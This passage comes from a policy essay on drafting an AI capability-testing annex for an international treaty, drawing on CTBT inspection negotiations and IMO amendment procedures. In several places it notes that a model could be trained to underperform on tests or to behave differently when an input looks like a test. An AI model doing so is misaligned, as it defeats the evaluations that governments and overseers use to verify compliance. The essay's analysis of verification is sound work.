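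Just as Russia demanded the inspectors' source code, a government whose company hands over a model will want to know what the test harness records, where it sends the data, and whether it gives the model help that a real attacker would not have. A checksum could again show that the software hasn't changed since both sides examined it.

But AI evaluators have more reason for secrecy than inspectors with a seismometer do, because a developer that has seen the tasks can train its model to solve them or, under a treaty, to fail them. Canada's institute, in a post on sharing information that AISI summarises, recommends withholding some test material, partly to avoid contaminating later tests. The two sides would therefore have to decide how much of the test the inspected party may examine, as it may examine equipment, and how much evaluators may keep secret.

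The developer may also have the best harness. A company has every reason to withhold the features that raise a score if a high score means a ban, even if it gladly supplies them when a high score is good publicity. If the evaluators had only a standard harness, they might measure something like Astra's 62.7 percent and never learn about the 99.9.

The long argument over "certified" equipment would recur with the judge models. An evaluator can certify that a judge is the agreed version and runs with the agreed settings, much as the Americans wanted the secretariat to certify calibration. A government that doubts the verdict will ask whether the judge can recognise a successful attack, or a fraud described in Telugu. That question is closer to Russia's view that certification should cover what an instrument can do.

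In an AI testing annex, managed access would concern what evaluators may see of the model. A developer could let them send prompts but, citing security, refuse to show them the weights or a version without safeguards. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows much less secrecy. Before a monitored training run, the technical body would receive all the training code and data, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the facility, but the technical body could request saved copies of the model, including the finished one.

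A finished copy of a model normally contains the weights, so anyone who steals it has the product itself. The technical body would hold the very thing it was inspecting, whereas delegates in Vienna argued over photographs. The draft requires the body to have "robust security practices". A government or company that had spent billions on the model would want that phrase spelled out, and the drafters would soon be writing their own rules on managed access.

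Updating a model during a test would be a little like quarry blasting near the seismometers. The developer would have to leave the model unchanged, because results from before and after an update would describe different models. Companies update their products often, so they might find this as inconvenient as Iran found the American request to limit activity around an inspection.

Confidentiality is harder to settle for AI tests than for the inspections under discussion in Vienna. The secrets in inspection data belong mainly to the inspected state, and its officials can say which ones worry them. A test of a dangerous model can also produce a working cyberattack or instructions for making a pathogen, which could harm any country. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but to withhold such details. That is sensible for an institute advising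 its own government, but a treaty verdict also has to convince governments that didn't run the test. If those governments see only a score, they have to trust whoever produced it, but if they see the transcript, some of them may learn how to carry out the attack.

### Where the comparison fails

A state can decide what to show inspectors at its own air base, but most AI models belong to private companies. An AI treaty would bind governments, which would then need laws to make the companies cooperate, so even a finished testing annex could have to wait for national legislatures. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1998 American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. That precedent is not very encouraging, because Congress passed the law the year after the convention took effect, and the United States still failed to submit its declaration on industrial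 sites within the convention's first three years.

Companies also change the politics of drafting. A diplomat in Vienna can usually ask the defence ministry what it needs to hide, whereas one negotiating an AI annex would depend on what the companies disclose. What one company treats as secret may also be ordinary practice at a rival. Governments might disagree with their own developers about whether a test should be strict.

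AI tests have a big advantage over nuclear inspections because evaluators can repeat them. A saved model stays the same, whereas the aftershocks that inspectors look for fade within weeks. If two governments disagree about the harness or the number of attempts, evaluators can run the test both ways, as the ARC Prize Foundation did, and show how much the choice matters. Negotiators therefore have less need to settle every detail in advance.

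Repeating a test helps only if the saved copy is the model that the developer actually uses, though. A test may also come too late if the weights are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly available, and accept that nobody could realistically stop people from using these.

Repeating a test also does not solve the problem of deliberate underperformance. A test ban violator can hide the entrance to a tunnel, but the arrival of inspectors does not change how the rock settles. An AI model, however, may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and a developer could train it to do so. Evaluators could then run the same test a hundred times and get consistent but misleading results.

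AI also changes much faster than nuclear explosions. The test-ban organisation held its three full-scale exercises over 18 years. Its instruments improved, but the aftershocks and gases that inspectors look for stayed the same. The institutes' network started with a pilot test of one model in November 2024, and by July 2025 it was publishing results on agents in eight languages besides English. Seah and colleagues found few public tests for agents and had to adapt some tasks written for chatbots.

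Coxhead's 2009 plan would have taken at least four years even if all had gone well. An AI annex drafted at that pace would describe tests for models that hardly anyone still used. The speed of change in AI is a good reason to keep details out of the treaty text, but it also means that a delegation asking to reopen a settled paragraph will often have a good reason.

AI tests also lack a natural physical standard. When the Americans and the Soviets argued about whether an explosion had exceeded 150 kilotons, both could try to measure its actual yield more accurately. A capability score depends partly on the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, so evaluators who choose these differently can still disagree after measuring more carefully. They need to agree on a convention before they can judge whether a score is correct.

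Training computation comes closest to a physical quantity, which helps explain why the drafts limit it. But Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, better algorithms and data will have made models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable, perhaps much more so. The technical body would have to keep reviewing the limit, and someone would have to test what the newer models can do to decide how far to lower it.

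## Drafting choices that could keep an AI testing annex from stalling

An annex on AI tests would need changes more often than an inspection manual does, so its drafters have to plan for revisions as well as a first text. At least six drafting choices could help. Each has some support in the manual's history, though some have already had problems elsewhere.

### Settle access, secrecy and consequences in the treaty

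Negotiators could decide in the treaty what evaluators may see, who learns the results and what happens when a model fails. The annex would then contain only parameters, such as the number of attempts per task. An annex entry belongs in the treaty if changing it would alter who can see what.

In August 2009, delegates at a CTBTO session debated the inspectors' safety. According to the leaked cable on the session, they readily accepted Russia's definitions of "safety" as protection from natural hazards and "security" as protection from illegal acts, but disagreed about who had to keep the team's equipment, data and samples secure. The Americans wanted the team to do it whenever it was present, Britain made the inspected state responsible for overall protection, and Russia did not want the state to be responsible for sealed samples. Coxhead suspended the discussion and asked for other wording.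 The experts could define the terms, but governments had to decide how to divide the responsibility.

Clear treaty text can end an argument quickly, as the rule on multiple-entry visas did at the same session.

The consequences of a failed test need the same treatment. Coxhead and Jepsen explain that the test-ban organisation only gathers evidence, and states judge for themselves whether someone broke the treaty. Under the chemical weapons ban and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, the agency responsible assesses the evidence and reports on compliance. An AI treaty could take either approach, but the choice affects the annex. If a failing score automatically bans a model, governments will fight over every number in the test. If a council of governments decides, the numbers matter less, but a powerful country may persuade the council to excuse a bad result. An automatic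 pause of a few weeks, followed by a vote, might be a tolerable compromise.

Trying to settle all this early may prevent any treaty. The test-ban negotiators nearly failed over four votes in the Executive Council, and they might well have missed their chance in 1996 if they had also needed to agree on source code. By postponing the inspection procedures, they got a signed treaty and a working network of monitoring stations.

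Postponing the details of testing would help an AI treaty less if tests were its main means of verification, because it would have no equivalent of the test ban's monitoring network to fall back on. If negotiators can't agree on the access needed to test for every kind of dangerous ability, they could start by fully settling the rules for one, such as cyberattacks. A treaty that limits only training computation could also do without capability tests for a while.

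### Attach a complete first version

The parties could sign a full testing annex together with the treaty, and it would apply until they replaced it. If a delegation then refused to compromise on a new rule, inspectors would still have the old one, whereas a dispute in Vienna left the inspectors there with no agreed rule.

The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea is a helpful precedent. *Conventions*, an explanation by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, says that governments adopted amendments to the previous convention, from 1960, six times between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments put all of them into a new convention, with the technical rules in its annex.

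Coxhead needed about three and a half years to turn the existing drafts into the model text that the CTBTO Preparatory Commission issued in 2008, longer than the roughly two and a half years it took to negotiate the whole test-ban treaty. To be finished faster, an AI annex would have to be much shorter than that 252-page text, and probably cruder.

The annex's first version might also be obsolete on the day it takes effect. But an outdated test mostly errs by passing models that should fail. A model that exceeds the limit with old tools would almost certainly exceed it with better ones, so a fail remains informative even as passes become less reliable. The first version could therefore limit how long a pass remains valid, perhaps to six months, and then require a new test. This works only while the tasks are still hard enough to tell models apart and developers have not trained their models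 to underperform on them.

Even if the first version of the annex is agreed, the second could stall. A government whose companies do well under a weak old test has a strong reason to keep it, so the annex also needs a way to change without everyone's consent.

### Let revisions take effect unless enough states object

The shipping agency's solution to its failed amendments is called tacit acceptance. A government that says nothing counts as having accepted the change. The text of the 1974 convention, reprinted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the steps for most of the technical annex:

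| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Circulation | All parties receive the proposal at least six months before a committee considers it |
| Adoption | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must agree, with at least a third of all parties present |
| Time to object | Two years, unless two-thirds of those voting choose another period of at least one year |
| Rejection | The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage |
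| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance, for every party that has not objected |
| Exemption | A party may give notice that it will not apply the change for up to a year, or longer if the committee has allowed it |

Suppose a convention has 150 parties. Forty want a change, ten oppose it, and the other hundred never respond. Under the old rule, the change would fail because it needs 100 acceptances. With tacit acceptance, it would pass because stopping it would take 51 objections.

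An objecting government is not bound by the amendment, but other parties need not honour its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers. They must honour the certificates of a government that has only taken the temporary exemption, so a country that needs more time has a reason to choose that instead of objecting. The convention has a stricter rule for changes to its articles and the first chapter of the annex, which need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only those that accept them.

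The IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Even that would be slow for AI. An annex could allow one month for circulation, two for objections and one more before the change takes effect. This would be much closer to the test ban treaty's simplified procedure for monitoring rules, in which silence counts as consent, than to Iran's demand that each state affirm every substantive change to the inspection manual.

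Governments may refuse rules they cannot veto, though. A prominent example is the shipping agency's Net-Zero Framework, which would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limit. A committee approved the text in April 2025 and was due to adopt it that October as an amendment to the convention on pollution from ships. But the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance, under which governments have to accept a change before it can take effect. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, explains that this would have made the starting date uncertain and probably much later, if the rules took effect at all. The text also contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance.

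The committee never voted on the procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Riviera, *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*). In February 2026 an American official, Marco Sylvester, warned that the agency's future was in danger if it made decisions without "explicit acceptance" (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026). By 3 December governments were about to postpone the framework again and reopen its emission targets (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). Observers expected the framework to enter into force in 2029 instead of 2027, though the committee still had to approve its report the next day.

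Governments had bundled the IMO's Net-Zero Framework with three uncontroversial amendments, including stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, so the adjournment delayed those amendments too. Governments later separated the Atlantic limits from the framework and adopted them at the next regular meeting in spring 2026, with entry into force on 1 September 2027, as inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports.

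Many opponents disputed the procedure partly because they disliked the framework's content, especially the charge. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now argue that compulsory payments don't belong in that annex. BIMCO points out that tacit acceptance has been the norm for 50 years. It seems to work well for adjustments and badly for a change that governments see as a new treaty. A revision that suddenly bans a company's best model would look more like the framework than like the Atlantic limits. The AI treaty should therefore set a range for each parameter and allow tacit acceptance only for changes within that range.

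The right to opt out also means that if the United States or China objected to a stricter test, the test would bind everyone except a country with some of the most advanced models. A rule like the one on tonnage, but counting computing power, would let any country with half of the total block a revision. The largest powers may insist on a veto anyway, but a deadline for objections would still help, because a government would have to object openly and on time instead of leaving disputed text in brackets for years.

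### Prescribe the result, not the method

An annex could specify what a test must be able to find and let the evaluators work out how. In the 2009 dispute over seismic stations, delegations argued about the distances between instruments. The secretariat's representative pointed out that there is always a threshold the stations have to detect, and that a table in the model text gave the spacing needed to reach it. Iran wanted that threshold properly defined. A rule such as "the network must detect an aftershock of magnitude −2 anywhere in the area" would have given Iran something to check. It would also have left the inspection team's leader free to place stations as the terrain required, as the Americans wanted.

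Shipping offers one such standard that governments have adopted and one that is in trouble. From 2028, ships in the North-East Atlantic will have to use fuel with no more than 0.10 percent sulphur, which a laboratory can check by testing a sample. The Net-Zero Framework also limits a result, the greenhouse gas emissions from a ship's fuel from production to use. Governments need life-cycle guidelines to calculate these emissions, and the guidelines were still unfinished in October 2025. Such a standard works only if people can tell whether it has been met, and even then governments can disagree over how strict it should be.

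This is a serious weakness for AI tests, since nobody can prove that evaluators have found everything a model can do. One possible substitute is a reference model in which a third party has hidden certain abilities. If the evaluators' method finds them, they have some reason to trust it on a model whose abilities nobody knows. But deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to find than those that arise in training, and the developer's government would want to know who prepared the reference model.

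### Apply the procedures before entry into force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, before it becomes binding, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Applying an AI testing annex provisionally would let evaluators discover bad rules during the years that ratification can take. The test ban's monitoring staff have had this kind of practice, but its inspectors have only had exercises.

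In 2008, Aust and colleagues examined whether to extend provisional application to the rest of the test ban before it entered into force. Supporters hoped that the states applying the treaty would show that it worked and persuade the others to ratify. States had applied treaties provisionally before, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed world trade on that basis for decades, and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

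Aust and colleagues found further provisional application of the test ban treaty impractical, concluding that it seemed "complicated without real benefits". The monitoring system belongs to the Preparatory Commission, whose members include states that have not ratified but pay for it, among them the United States and China. The ratifying states could not take the system over without the approval of these non-ratifying members. Inspections would be harder still, because the Commission has no power to carry them out. The willing states would have to set up a costly parallel organisation, and Russia was unlikely to accept voluntary inspections while the United States and China stayed out. Aust and colleagues advised supporters to help with the inspection manual instead, because few countries had taken part in negotiating it.

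An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by including, from the start, a clause that lets it apply provisionally before ratification. Two governments with their own testing institutes could then begin by examining one model each, without a large organisation. They would still need legal authority to make companies hand over models, which an unratified treaty might not provide.

Provisional application can also make ratification seem less urgent. The trade agreement, for example, never entered into force, although it eventually led to the World Trade Organization. With the test ban, China and some other governments did not want countries to enjoy all the benefits of the monitoring network without committing to the treaty. An end date for the provisional period, after which a government must ratify or lose access to other countries' results, would address both concerns. But if governments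 still refused to ratify, the tests would end.

### Run trials whose results count

Joint trials help if governments agree beforehand which passage the results will be used to settle. In 2009 the secretariat had a measured figure for the time needed to analyse aftershock data, but the group had no agreed way to use it in the text and postponed the passage.

Before a trial, the parties to an AI annex could agree in writing that one testing team is enough if a second team, using the same harness, scores within five points of the first in nine out of ten tests, and that the annex will otherwise require two. They would know both possible outcomes without knowing which one the trial would produce. The experiment that the Americans and Soviets designed together in 1988, before they agreed on their protocol, is an encouraging precedent.

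Evaluators have to be involved early. In 2009, the head of the test-ban secretariat's evaluation section told delegates that involving evaluators when staff designed exercises had not always worked well and needed to start sooner. Japan stressed that evaluators must be independent. People who design a trial they will be judged on can easily avoid the awkward cases.

The hardest part of running a trial is finding a realistic model to test. Governments would offer one that is already public, but a trial on it cannot show how a company behaves when it has secrets to protect. The Kazakhstan exercise had the same limitation. A trial can show how many attempts it takes before new successes become rare, but it can't settle whether foreign evaluators may see a model's weights.

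### One clause in two versions

A clause on elicitation shows how several of these choices work together. The first invented version resembles the flexible text on seismic stations that the Americans proposed in 2009:

> Evaluators shall make every reasonable effort to elicit the model's full capabilities. They shall use appropriate tools and continue for as long as the lead evaluator directs, with due regard for the security interests of the developer's state. The parties shall agree on detailed procedures.

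The second is less elegant:

> 1. The test must have at least a 95 percent chance of revealing an ability that the model shows in one attempt out of 100.
> 2. Before the test, the evaluators must use the same test harness to find at least nine of ten abilities hidden in the approved reference model.
> 3. Article 6 of the treaty determines what the evaluators may see. Nothing in this annex changes it.
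> 4. The technical body may change the figures in paragraphs 1 and 2 within the limits in Article 7. A change takes effect after 90 days unless more than a third of the parties object in writing. Until a change takes effect, the existing figures apply.

Diplomats could probably agree on the first version quickly, and it gives good evaluators plenty of freedom. Problems would start with the detailed procedures. Delegates in 2009 had already had trouble with an undefined "reasonable effort" and with the team leader's freedom to decide how long to record. "Full capabilities" is worse, because a developer and the evaluators can always disagree about whether the evaluators have seen enough. The words "due regard" would bring the dispute over secrecy into a clause about testing.

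Paragraph 1 of the second version requires evaluators to make 299 attempts, if the attempts are independent. A government that finds this excessive can propose a 90 percent chance, which takes 230 attempts. The two sides can then settle on a number in between, as the Americans and Chinese did in 1996 when they chose 30 votes. It is much harder to find a compromise between "appropriate tools" and "approved tools".

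The requirement could be expensive. Making 299 attempts at each of 100 tasks takes 29,900 runs, and some tasks may take an agent many hours. If the model is deliberately underperforming, the attempts are not independent, and 299 failures prove little. Paragraph 2 is meant to catch a weak method, but ten hidden abilities allow only a rough check. A team that finds 70 percent of such abilities on average would still pass about 15 percent of the time, and one that finds 95 percent would fail about 9 percent of the time.

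Negotiators would also have to write Articles 6 and 7 first. The second version is less likely to stall because the argument about access has already taken place, and because there is still a usable test if negotiators deadlock over the figures.

### Where the choices conflict

If governments run joint trials before signing a complete first version of the annex, they will sign later, and the results may describe models that are already out of date. If they sign first, the early figures will be partly guesses. They could sign with rough figures and schedule a trial to decide the first revision, but they would have to accept that some early verdicts will be wrong.

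Settling the political questions in the treaty itself makes the answers harder to revise later. The test ban's limit of 40 inspectors is almost impossible to change, and an AI treaty that defines access too narrowly could rule out a better test invented two years later. A broad definition leaves more for the technical body to decide, which a cautious government would want to avoid.

Prescribing results also makes it harder to write a complete annex. A list of results is short, but new evaluators need instructions too. If the technical body writes them, it will have work instructions that the other side has never accepted, as the secretariat in Vienna does. Putting the instructions in the annex instead gives governments more to object to.

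Provisional application and tacit acceptance are awkward to combine because the treaty has no parties before it enters into force. If every signatory may object to a revision, countries that never intend to ratify can help block it. If only countries that have ratified may object, the others must apply revisions they cannot oppose. Governments may also agree to provisional tests only if a failing model faces no consequences. The trial period would then reveal little about how governments behave when a company stands to lose its product.
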